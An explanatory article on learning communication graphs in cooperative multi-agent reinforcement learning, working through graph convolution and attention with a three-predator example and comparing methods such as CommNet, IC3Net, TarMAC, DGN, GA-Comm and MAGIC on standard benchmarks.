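# Learning communication graphs for multi-agent reinforcement learning: heat diffusion, weighted graph networks and transformers before language-model agents

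## What a communication graph is and why a team of agents needs one

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs, called agents, act in one environment and learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent usually observes only part of the environment, so passing messages can help the team. A communication graph shows which agents receive messages from which others, with the agents as nodes and the channels between them as links. Since 2016, researchers have built many methods for learning such a graph along with the team's behaviour. Some borrow the mathematics of heat diffusion, some use graph networks whose link weights depend on earlier time steps, and some use the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

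### Three predators and one prey

A common exercise in the field is a small hunt on a grid. Three predators start on random squares of a five-by-five board, and one prey stays still somewhere on it. At each time step a predator moves one square or stays put, and it sees only the squares close to it. In *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) define the rewards for a cooperative version. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey. It then stays there and earns 0.05 per step times the number of predators that have arrived. The team's total reward per step is therefore −0.05 with one predator on the prey, 0.15 with two and 0.45 with all three.

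Suppose predator 1 has the prey in sight and predators 2 and 3 see empty squares. Without messages, 2 and 3 can only keep searching. Singh and colleagues found that three predators on the small board took about 16.5 steps on average to finish without communication, out of a maximum of 20, and about 9 with it. Those counts come from a variant in which a predator's reward does not depend on how many others reach the prey. In the cooperative variant, the average reward rose from 0.48 to 1.56 with messages.

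Researchers usually write such a problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle$. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$ from the set $S$. Each of the $n$ agents receives an observation from the set $Z$, which the function $O$ determines from the state, and picks an action from $U$. The joint action $\mathbf{u}$ moves the environment to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$. Every agent receives the same reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Under partial observability, each agent must choose its action from its own history of observations and actions, so predator 3 cannot base its choice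 on $s$.

Learning adds a second difficulty. To predator 3, the other two predators are part of the surroundings, and they are learning too. Early in training predator 1 wanders at random; later it heads somewhere on purpose. The same move by predator 3 in the same state then has different consequences from one week of training to the next. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, express this as an inequality. If $a_i$ is one agent's action and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ are the policies of all $N$ agents, then in general

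$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

as soon as any policy changes. The environment is non-stationary from the point of view of a single agent. The usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning (learning a value for each action) no longer hold, and stored experience goes stale. The trouble disappears once one conditions on everybody's actions, because $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the same whatever the policies are.

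This is the main reason for the field's usual compromise, centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training mostly happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read the full state and all the agents' actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

Lowe and colleagues tested the idea on a pair of agents. The speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and the listener has to go there without knowing which one it is. When each agent learned separately, the listener came to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. With the same communication channel, but with a critic (a network that scores actions) that received both agents' actions during training, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time.

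### One round of messages, in numbers

These definitions follow *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026). The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per agent, and $A_{ji} = 1$ when agent $i$ receives messages from agent $j$. The edge weight $w_{ji}$ is a number that scales the messages from agent $j$ to agent $i$. In a fully connected graph, every agent receives messages from every other, so 3 agents have 6 one-way links and 27 agents have 702.

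Put the three predators in a row, with 1 and 3 too far apart to reach each other. Predator 2 exchanges messages with both, and each predator also keeps its own features, which counts as a link to itself:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In message passing, each node updates its features by combining those of its neighbours. Graph convolution does this with a weighted sum followed by a learned matrix:

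$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} c_{ji}\, h_j W \Big), \qquad c_{ji} = \frac{w_{ji}}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}$$

Here $h_j$ is agent $j$'s feature vector before the round and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ is agent $i$'s after it. $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ receives from, including itself, and the degree $d_i$ is the size of that set. $W$ is the round's learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The square root keeps agents with many links from having too much influence.

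Each feature vector holds three numbers: a flag that is 1 if the predator sees the prey, then the prey's column and row. The prey is in column 4, row 2. Only predator 1 sees it, so predator 1 starts with (1, 4, 2) and the others start with (0, 0, 0). For simplicity, we assume that all edge weights are 1, $W$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Predators 1 and 3 have degree 2, and predator 2 has degree 3.

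After one round, predator 2 holds (0.41, 1.63, 0.82), which is predator 1's vector multiplied by $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$. Dividing the second and third numbers by the first recovers the position, column 4, row 2. Predator 3 still holds zeros, because its only neighbour, predator 2, had nothing to pass on when the round began. In the second round predator 2 forwards what it has, and predator 3 ends with (0.17, 0.67, 0.33). The same division recovers the position, which has crossed two links although predators 1 and 3 never exchanged a message. The relay needs only a connected graph, meaning one with a path between any two agents. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) uses it to let each agent estimate the global state from its neighbours' messages alone.

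The signal fades on the way, since convolution fixes the weights by counting links and pays no attention to content. Graph attention computes the weights from the features themselves. In the form that Shaik and colleagues write out, agent $i$ first scores each neighbour $j$, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then takes the weighted sum:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{q}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}^i \,\Vert\, \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}^j]\big), \quad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \quad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \alpha_{ij} \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}^j\Big)$$

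The double bar joins two vectors end to end, $\mathbf{q}$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Suppose training has produced a $\mathbf{q}$ that makes each score twice the sender's flag. Predator 2 then gives predator 1 a score of 2, and itself and predator 3 scores of 0. Predator 1's share is $e^2/(e^2+2) \approx 0.79$, nearly twice its share under convolution. The flag in each predator's features changes as follows.

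| Predator | Start | Convolution, round 1 | Convolution, round 2 | Attention, round 1 | Attention, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.65 |

In this toy case, as in real networks, a sparse graph does not necessarily reduce the number of messages. The row of predators sends four messages per round, or eight over two rounds, whereas a fully connected team would send six in one round. The team saves messages only by dropping those that nobody needs. Here, one message from predator 1 to predator 2 and one from predator 2 to predator 3 would have been enough.

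A sum also loses information. Suppose predator 3 sees a second prey in column 2, row 4. Convolution gives predator 2 a multiple of (1, 4, 2) + (1, 2, 4) = (2, 6, 6), and dividing by the first number now gives column 3, row 3, where there is no prey. Real feature vectors are longer (Singh and colleagues use 128 numbers), which leaves more room to keep messages apart, but their size stays the same however many teammates' messages are added.

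### If messages cost nothing

Decision theorists had worked out why a team might remove a communication link before deep networks were used in this field. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) extends the Dec-POMDP with a set of possible messages for each agent and a penalty for sending them. It then considers the extreme case in which messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and without errors, and can contain an agent's whole observation. The agents also remember everything and share one reward.

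Under these assumptions, telling everybody everything is at least as good as any other way of communicating, including schemes in which agents stay silent, send summaries or even lie. A team that shares all its observations can work out which messages any other scheme would have produced at each step. Each agent can therefore reconstruct what it would have believed under that scheme and act in exactly the same way.

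Pynadath and Tambe show that the team's planning problem then reduces to that of a single agent that receives everyone's observations and chooses everyone's actions. The general problem, for two or more agents, is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With free messages it becomes PSPACE-complete, like planning for one agent with partial observations. If the pooled observations also determine the true state, it is P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time.

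Removing a link from a communication graph can only reduce the information agents receive. If messages have no overhead, arrive instantly and are complete, a team with a sparse graph therefore cannot outperform a team with a fully connected one when both play optimally. A sparse graph seems to have two possible advantages: it can reduce communication overhead that this model leaves out, or it can make good behaviour easier to learn.

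Communication uses bandwidth, risks giving information away to competitors, and requires computation to prepare each message, as Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) note in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. Their model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, assigns a penalty to every message, which is zero for the silent message. The designer can then centralise the team at will, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) puts it, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

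Goldman and Zilberstein prove that sending raw observations does as well as any other language if every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount and the agents' pooled observations reveal the state. This fails when the penalties differ, since sending one coordinate may carry a smaller penalty than sending two and be just as useful. Penalties also make planning hard again, because deciding when to send messages is, in general, as hard as planning without any. This is one reason to learn a graph, even an imperfect one, instead of computing the best one.

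The argument from easier learning is less straightforward, because the theorem is about the best possible policies and training rarely finds those. A single controller for three predators with five moves each chooses among 125 joint moves, and for ten predators it chooses among about 9.8 million. A network that must also fit all incoming messages into a fixed-size vector does not share everything in the theorem's sense, whatever its graph looks like. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues also point out that what a faraway agent observes is often of no use to the receiver and can add irrelevant context.

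An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how far training can fall short even when the graph stays the same. In simulated traffic, cars that could see only their own position had to cross a junction without colliding. Two networks both sent every car's message to every other car at every step. One learned from the average reward of all the cars and succeeded in 54.3% of episodes at medium difficulty. The other gave each car its own reward and succeeded in 89.3%. The networks were equally free in what they could send and to whom, so the gap comes entirely from learning. Changing the graph could plausibly help in the same way, by making the learning problem easier, but an experiment has to show this and separate the graph's effect from everything else that changes when one network replaces another.

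### Which links, how heavy, and when

Designing a communication graph involves three choices, which papers often don't separate: which links exist (where the adjacency matrix has a 1), how much weight each link has, and when the team uses a link. The worked example used the same links throughout, but the flag that reached predator 3 was 0.17 with convolution's weights and 0.65 with attention's. A static graph stays fixed once training ends, while a dynamic graph changes from one time step to the next. Predators 1 and 2 may have a lot to tell each other during the hunt and nothing once both are standing on the prey.

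The choices overlap, since a link with zero weight has the same effect as no link, but they differ in how much communication they require. Soft attention gives every message a learned weight, and the exponential in its formula never produces an exact zero, so every message must be sent before the receiver can discount it. Hard attention keeps or drops each link, so it can avoid sending some messages.

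Hard choices are difficult to train because networks learn by following gradients, and a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. A common solution is the Gumbel trick, which samples a discrete choice while still passing a gradient through it. Lowe and colleagues already used it in 2017 for messages made of discrete symbols. Either a central coordinator collects all the messages and computes the graph, or the agents compute it themselves through direct exchange.

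### Silent baselines and test beds

Judging whether a communication graph helps requires a comparison with good teams that send no messages. The usual baselines are QMIX and MAPPO. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) learns a value function for each agent from that agent's own history. During training only, it mixes these values into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises, so when each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets its highest-valued joint action. MAPPO, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), applies the single-agent algorithm PPO, which limits how far one update can move a policy, and adds a value function that can use global information during training.

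Most of the experiments run on a handful of simulated environments, which differ a good deal in how much an agent can see.

The particle world is a flat space with simple moving bodies. In its cooperative navigation task, agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Lowe and colleagues let each agent observe the relative positions of all the other agents and the landmarks, so the agents need to agree on who goes where more than they need further information.

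The name "predator-prey" refers to two different games. In the particle world, several slow predators chase one faster prey around obstacles. In the grid version, which is the three-predator example above, the prey stands still and the predators have to find it.

In traffic junction, the crossing task from the experiment with the two reward schemes, cars enter a junction at random and choose only between gas and brake. When each car could see only its own square, teams without messages succeeded in 3.4% of episodes at medium difficulty, so the task does test communication.

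SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of Samvelyan and colleagues, is a set of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II, such as five marines against six. Each agent controls one unit, sees enemies and teammates within a distance of nine and can shoot up to a distance of six. The score is the share of games won against the game's built-in AI. An agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on a revised version, points out that the game provides no message channel at test time. MAPPO, without communication between agents, already reaches a median win rate of at least 84% on every map that Yu and colleagues tried.

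*Google Research Football* (2019) introduced a physics-based 3D football simulator with practice scenarios of increasing difficulty, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. In the scenarios Yu and colleagues used, each player's observation already contains the full state of the game. Players therefore cannot learn anything new about the pitch from a teammate's message, though they could still learn what that teammate is about to do.

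## From broadcasting to chosen links, 2016–2021

In the first neural networks that learned to communicate, every agent sent a vector to every other agent, and training determined only what the vectors contained. Over the next five years, researchers made the communication graph learnable too, one part at a time. The formulas below keep the previous section's notation, where $i$ is the receiving agent, $j$ is a sending agent and $n$ is the number of agents.

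### One average for everybody

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced a network called CommNet. Each agent receives the average of all the other agents' feature vectors and combines it with its own:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} h_j, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = f(h_i, c_i)$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network that all agents share, and the agents typically run two such rounds before acting. Dividing by $n-1$ keeps the result on the same scale when agents join or leave. CommNet's communication graph is fully connected, and every link has weight $1/(n-1)$. Training changes only $f$ and the encoder that turns an observation into $h_i$.

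Every operation in the formula is smooth, so the gradient runs from the receiver's action back through the average to the sender's part of the network. Training can therefore adjust a message according to its effect on the receiver's action. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), published in the same month, introduced DIAL, which also passes gradients between agents, through a noisy channel and only during training.

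Sukhbaatar and his co-authors first tested CommNet on a game with 500 agents and five levers. In each round, five randomly chosen agents each pull a lever, and the reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own identity number. When trained with reinforcement learning, CommNet teams pulled 94% of the levers and teams without messages pulled 59%. Five agents choosing at random would average about 67%, so the baseline without messages was weak.

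The traffic junction is a better test. In the original version, up to ten cars share a 14×14 grid, each car sees the 3×3 block of squares around it, and an episode fails if any two cars collide within 40 steps. Over five training runs, cars with simple feed-forward controllers failed in 20.6% of episodes without messages and in 2.2% with CommNet. With an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, cars failed in 9.4% of episodes without messages and in 1.6% with CommNet. Memory alone thus gave the feed-forward cars much of the improvement that messages gave them.

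The average treats a car at the same junction and a car on the far side of the map alike, which is an obvious weakness. If every predator in the hunt from the previous section hears every other, predator 2 receives half of predator 1's vector in a team of three. In a team of ten it receives a ninth, added to whatever the eight predators that have seen nothing send. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their cars had partly adapted to this. Most of the vectors the cars sent were close to zero, which they suggest is because, on a shared channel, "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". The rest fell into clusters that corresponded to particular positions near the junction and to another car braking.

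They also tried averaging only over the cars within a certain range, which turns the broadcast into a dynamic communication graph. On a harder map, with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, this version failed in 21.1% of episodes, compared with 22.5% for the full broadcast and 26.9% without messages. The runs varied by several percentage points, so one can conclude little more than that leaving out distant cars did no harm.

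IC3Net takes another approach and lets each agent decide whether to send at all. It comes from Singh and colleagues, and it is the network with individual rewards in the traffic experiment of the previous section. The network with the average reward was CommNet. IC3Net adds a gate $g_j$, which is 1 if agent $j$ sends and 0 if it stays silent:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\, C \sum_{j \neq i} g_j h_j, \qquad g_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

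$C$ is a learned matrix. A small network reads $h_j$, computes the probabilities of sending and staying silent, and samples the gate for the next time step. Gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, so Singh and colleagues train the gate with REINFORCE, which makes a sampled choice more likely when a high reward followed and less likely when a low one did. REINFORCE works for any discrete choice, but its gradient estimates are noisy because the reward also depends on everything else that happened in the episode.

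Their largest hunt had ten predators on a 20×20 board, a limit of 80 steps and five training runs. IC3Net teams took 52.4 steps on average, CommNet teams took 76.5, and predators with individual rewards and no messages took 75.0, so broadcasting gave CommNet no advantage. Broadcasting hurt performance in a search task in the original StarCraft, where ten medics looked for an enemy medic on a 50×50 map. The medics succeeded in 64.2% of games with IC3Net, 35.4% with individual rewards and no messages, and 9.2% with CommNet. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tend to gather at one point and explore from there, which is a poor way to search a map.

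IC3Net differs from CommNet in two respects, the gate and the individual rewards, and the results suggest that the rewards mattered more in cooperative tasks. When the predators earned more for arriving together, their gates stayed close to 1 throughout. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that training in cooperative settings went faster with the gate fixed at 1, so they fixed it in the traffic junction. The gate mattered more when interests diverged. Competing predators sent messages while searching and stopped once they had reached the prey, and a prey that could broadcast learned not to. These results agree with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that a team with a shared reward and free messages gains nothing by withholding them.

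Even where silence is useful, IC3Net's gate is coarse, because an agent sends to everybody or to nobody. ATOC, another method from 2018, has a similar limit. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), its agents choose when to open a communication group, but the group consists of whichever agents are in their field.

### A weight for each pair

The next step was to give every receiver its own mixture of messages. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into two parts, a signature $k_j$ of 16 numbers and a value $v_j$ of 32 numbers. The signature describes the kind of agent the message is for, and the value holds the content. Each receiver computes a query $q_i$ from its own features, compares it with every signature, and turns the matches into shares:

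$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\big(q_i^{\top} k_l / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $d$ is the length of the signature. A message gets a large share only if the sender's signature matches the receiver's query, so both agents influence who listens to whom. The networks that produce signatures, values and queries learn from the task reward, with no labels for what a signature should mean. The sum includes the receiver's own message, which helps when an agent has reached its goal and should ignore the others.

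The matching is visible in one test task, where four agents move around a 50×50 picture of coloured shapes. Each sees a 5×5 patch and has to find a given colour. In one episode agent 2 passes over something blue, and agent 4, which is looking for blue, immediately gives agent 2's message a high share of its attention and later reaches that spot. When all four agents looked for red, TarMAC did no better than plain averaging. Both succeeded in 89.5% of episodes, compared with 83.6% for agents that did not communicate. When two looked for red, one for green and one for blue, the success rate was 85.8% with TarMAC, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% with no communication. With standard errors above two points, attention's advantage over averaging is small, but it appears where one would expect it, in a team whose members need different things.

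On the hard traffic junction, with up to 20 cars that each see a 3×3 block, Das and colleagues measured success rates, averaged over five seeds, of 74.1% without messages, 78.9% with CommNet, 84.6% with one round of TarMAC and 97.1% with two. The second round added more than the change from CommNet's averaging to attention did. Message length mattered much less, and values of a single number did almost as well as values of 64 numbers.

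A further experiment better isolates the effect of the weights by keeping IC3Net's gate and training and replacing only its averaging with TarMAC's attention. Ten predators on the 20×20 board then needed 41.7 steps on average, compared with 52.4 for plain IC3Net. With a second round of communication, they needed 35.6.

TarMAC does not remove any links, though. Every agent still broadcasts its whole message to all the others, and soft attention gives even a useless message some share. In the example from the previous section, predator 1 got a share of 0.79 with a score of 2 against two vectors with scores of 0. With 19 such vectors instead of two, its share falls to $e^2/(e^2+19) \approx 0.28$, and the irrelevant vectors take up the remaining 72%. Training can compensate by producing more extreme scores, but the useful score would have to rise from 2 to about 4.3 to restore the share of 0.79.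 Das and colleagues describe a "leakage" through low but non-zero shares, which worried them in competitive games, where it gives information to opponents.

A simple remedy is to compute the shares over fewer agents. Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, link each agent only to agents nearby. Their method, called DGN, uses almost the same attention formula:

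$$\alpha_{ij}^{m} = \frac{\exp\big(\tau\, (W_Q^m h_i)^{\top} W_K^m h_j\big)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp\big(\tau\, (W_Q^m h_i)^{\top} W_K^m h_k\big)}$$

The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ now contains only agent $i$ and its neighbours, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The index $m$ identifies one of several attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism with their own learned matrices $W_Q^m$ and $W_K^m$. A small network combines the outputs of all heads into the agent's new features. DGN stacks two such layers so that information can cross two links, as it did between predators 1 and 3. Another network then uses the agent's own features and the outputs of both layers to estimate the value of each action.

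The second new element is a penalty on abrupt changes in attention. Cooperation usually takes several steps, and an agent that switches partners at every step will not finish anything. DGN therefore adds a term to the usual Q-learning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \big(y_i - Q_i\big)^2 + \lambda\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_i^m(t)\, \Vert\, \alpha_i^m(t+1)\big)$$

The first part is the squared gap between the estimated value $Q_i$ and its target $y_i$. The second penalizes changes in agent $i$'s shares from one time step to the next, for each of the $M$ heads in the upper layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of shares are equal and grows as they move apart. If an agent's shares for three agents go from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence is about 0.04. If they jump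 to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), it is about 1.46. The comparison makes sense only if the neighbours stay the same, so during training the researchers hold the graph fixed for each pair of consecutive steps.

Their main experiment is a battle on a 30×30 grid between 20 learning agents and 12 stronger enemies. An enemy dies after six hits, and the simulation replaces every casualty so each side's numbers stay constant. After 2,000 training episodes, each method played 30 test games of 300 steps.

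| Method | What an agent receives | Kills | Deaths | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | attention over 3 neighbours, two layers | 220 | 97 | 2.27 |
| DGN without the penalty | the same | 208 | 101 | 2.06 |
| DGN without penalty or attention | average over neighbours, two layers | 121 | 84 | 1.44 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | average action of the other agents | 193 | 92 | 2.09 |
| CommNet | average over everybody | 7 | 27 | 0.26 |
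| Independent Q-learning | nothing | 2 | 74 | 0.03 |

The third and fifth rows come closest to testing the graph, since both methods average and differ mainly in whom they average over. The gap is very large, but the DGN variant also has the layered structure that passes on features from each round, and Jiang and colleagues credit that structure for the difference. CommNet's agents ended up running away and huddling together. The mean-field method, which summarises the other agents by their average action, did about as well as DGN without the penalty, so DGN's advantage over the best rival in kills per death depends on the penalty. Without the penalty, DGN's agents more often dropped a chase when a new enemy or teammate appeared nearby.

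The neighbourhoods, however, are chosen by distance rather than learned. The researchers set the number of neighbours to three, partly because their software could not handle a varying number. In a second game, in which agents share food, performance improved as the number rose from one to three, but with four it fell back to the level of one. Changing this hand-set number by one can therefore undo the method's advantage. The distance rule is also a problem, because the three cars nearest to a given car may all be queueing behind it, while the one it is about to hit comes from the other side of the junction.

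### Learning which links to cut

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) criticize distance rules in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*. They argue that in a large system nobody can specify in advance which agents matter to which, and that a fixed rule does not adjust when the situation changes. They also object to using soft attention alone, because it always gives irrelevant agents a small weight. Their mechanism, G2ANet, starts from a fully connected graph, uses hard attention to decide which links to keep, and then uses soft attention to weight those links. The version in which agents communicate is called GA-Comm.

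For each receiver $i$, the hard stage goes through the other agents one by one and reads the pair $(h_i, h_j)$. It uses a bidirectional LSTM, which runs through the list forwards and backwards, because a one-directional network would decide about the first agent in the list without having seen the rest. The output for each pair is a score for keeping the link and a score for dropping it. The Gumbel trick then turns the scores into a decision. It adds random noise to both and takes the higher one, and for the backward pass it uses a smooth approximation of that choice. The network thereby learns from a gradient how each link affected the action, whereas IC3Net's gate learns only from the reward that followed. With $g_{ji} = 1$ for a kept link from $j$ to $i$, and learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$, the rest is

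$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big(g_{ji}\,(W_K h_j)^{\top} W_Q h_i\big), \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ji}\, \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

The factor $g_{ji}$ in the sum removes a dropped agent's message completely, but the same factor inside the exponential does not remove that agent's share. For a dropped agent the exponent is 0, and $\exp(0)$ is 1, so if the shares add up to 1 over all the other agents, the dropped ones still take up part of the total. In a team of 20 where agent $i$ keeps one sender with a score of 2 and drops the other 18, that sender gets a share of only $e^2/(e^2+18) \approx 0.29$, which weakens the one useful message.

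Liu and colleagues tested GA-Comm on three difficulty levels of the traffic junction task, with cars that see only their own position and ten runs per method. With five cars, GA-Comm had a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 93.2% for IC3Net and 93.5% for CommNet. The rates were 97.6%, 90.8% and 78.8% with ten cars, and 82.3%, 70.9% and 6.5% with twenty. GA-Comm's lead over IC3Net grew with the number of cars. In the snapshot they show, the cars have split into groups that mostly gather around one junction each, and each car ignores the other groups.

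The experiment does not separate the effects of the two stages, since neither baseline uses soft attention. In a second experiment, on the particle version of predator-prey, the researchers came closer to separating them by putting the two-stage mechanism into the critic and comparing it with MAAC, whose critic uses soft attention alone. The two-stage version learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the more complex network.

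Their graph is undirected, although predator 1 may have something to tell predator 2 without needing an answer, and the team uses only one graph for one round of messages. *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) removes both restrictions with a method called MAGIC, in which a Scheduler builds the graphs and a Message Processor passes messages along them.

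The Scheduler first runs graph attention over the whole team, so that each agent's features $e_i$ contain something about the others. It then joins the features of every ordered pair, feeds them to a small network, and samples a 0 or 1 for each possible link with the Gumbel trick. The result for round $l$ is a directed adjacency matrix with entries $g_{ji}^{(l)}$, and the next round gets a new matrix from a separate network. The Message Processor uses graph attention with the link decision outside the exponential:

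$$\alpha_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{g_{ji}^{(l)} \exp\big(s_{ij}^{(l)}\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{ki}^{(l)} \exp\big(s_{ik}^{(l)}\big)}, \qquad m_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^{(l)}\, W^{(l)} m_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $m_j^{(l-1)}$ is agent $j$'s message vector before the round, and $s_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the attention score from the previous section. A dropped sender now adds nothing to the denominator either, so the kept senders' shares add up to 1. Because $g$ enters by multiplication, the gradient of the task reward also reaches the Scheduler, so it requires no separate training signal.

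Separate graphs for each round can represent the two-message relay that was enough for the three predators, with the first message in one graph and the second in the next. In one recorded hunt with ten predators, the learned graphs were dense until the first predator reached the prey at step 23 and sparse afterwards.

The most informative result comes from a football scenario in which three attackers play against a defender and a goalkeeper, and the only reward is +1 for a goal. Over five seeds, MAGIC scored in 98.2% of episodes, GA-Comm in 88.8%, IC3Net with TarMAC's attention in 73.5%, plain IC3Net in 70.0% and CommNet in 59.2%. Niu and colleagues also ran MAGIC without the Scheduler, so that every player heard every other, and it scored in 91.0% of episodes. Each player already observes the whole state of the game, so the gain of about seven points from the Scheduler suggests that the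 sparser graph made good behaviour easier to learn. The evidence is modest, because the score without the Scheduler has a margin of ±4.6 points and the test covers a single scenario with three agents.

### The same junction in five papers

All but one of these methods have a published score on the hard traffic junction, which has up to 20 cars on an 18×18 grid. The table gives success rates in per cent, with one column per paper.

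| Method | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Das and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a car sees | 3×3 squares | 3×3 squares | own square | own square | limited view |
| No messages | 73.1 | 74.1 | 35.0 to 47.0 | – | – |
| CommNet | 77.5 | 78.9 | 50.2 | 6.5 | 66.7 |
| IC3Net | – | – | 72.4 | 70.9 | 85.4 |
| TarMAC | – | 84.6 or 97.1 | – | – | 88.1 |
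| GA-Comm | – | – | – | 82.3 | 95.8 |
| MAGIC | – | – | – | – | 98.0 |

TarMAC's two figures in the second column are for one and two rounds of communication, and its figure in the last column is for the combination with IC3Net. The first two columns agree well, but the others do not, and CommNet's score ranges from 6.5% to 78.9% on nominally the same task. Part of this variation comes from how much each car sees, but Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both blinded their cars and got 50.2% and 6.5% respectively. Scores therefore cannot be compared across columns, and the size of an improvement over CommNet depends heavily on which study's CommNet score is used as the baseline.

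The results in the last column also involve no learned links. Niu and colleagues let all cars communicate at every step in every method to speed up training, and they switched off MAGIC's Scheduler. Singh and colleagues had fixed their gate at 1 for a similar reason. MAGIC's 98.0% therefore comes from weighing messages on a fully connected graph. Only Liu and colleagues' column has results for a method that drops links between particular cars.

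### Who computes the graph

The formulas don't specify where the computation takes place. In CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC, each agent broadcasts and each receiver does its own averaging or weighing. But GA-Comm and MAGIC, which learn their links, need the features of both agents to decide whether agent $i$ should hear from agent $j$. They also use the rest of the team's features, because GA-Comm's LSTM reads the full list before it settles any link and MAGIC's Scheduler begins with graph attention over all agents. Agent $i$ therefore cannot work out that $j$'s message is irrelevant until it has, in effect, received it.

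So both methods need a central coordinator, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call a proxy, during execution. In their description, all agents send their encoded observations to the coordinator at each time step. The coordinator builds the graph, runs all rounds of message passing internally, and sends each agent its final vector. Such methods count as decentralised execution because the agents still choose their own actions, but the coordinator runs the communication policy. No message travels along a link of the learned graph; the graph only specifies which vectors the coordinator combines.

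No coordinator is needed if only the critic uses the graph, because the critic exists only during training. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues put two methods in this group: DICG, which uses graph convolution, and the actor-critic version of G2ANet.

DGN agents communicate by direct exchange. At each step, an agent exchanges features with its neighbours, computes its attention shares, and then exchanges the updated features. Proximity determines the graph, so it doesn't have to be computed, and an agent never has to reach anyone beyond its neighbours, however many layers the network has. This also makes it easy to add agents. In a third experiment, the agents were data packets travelling through a network of 20 routers. A policy trained with 20 packets kept delays lower than shortest-path routing with up to 140 packets, without retraining. The more recent method of Shaik and colleagues also uses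 direct exchange.

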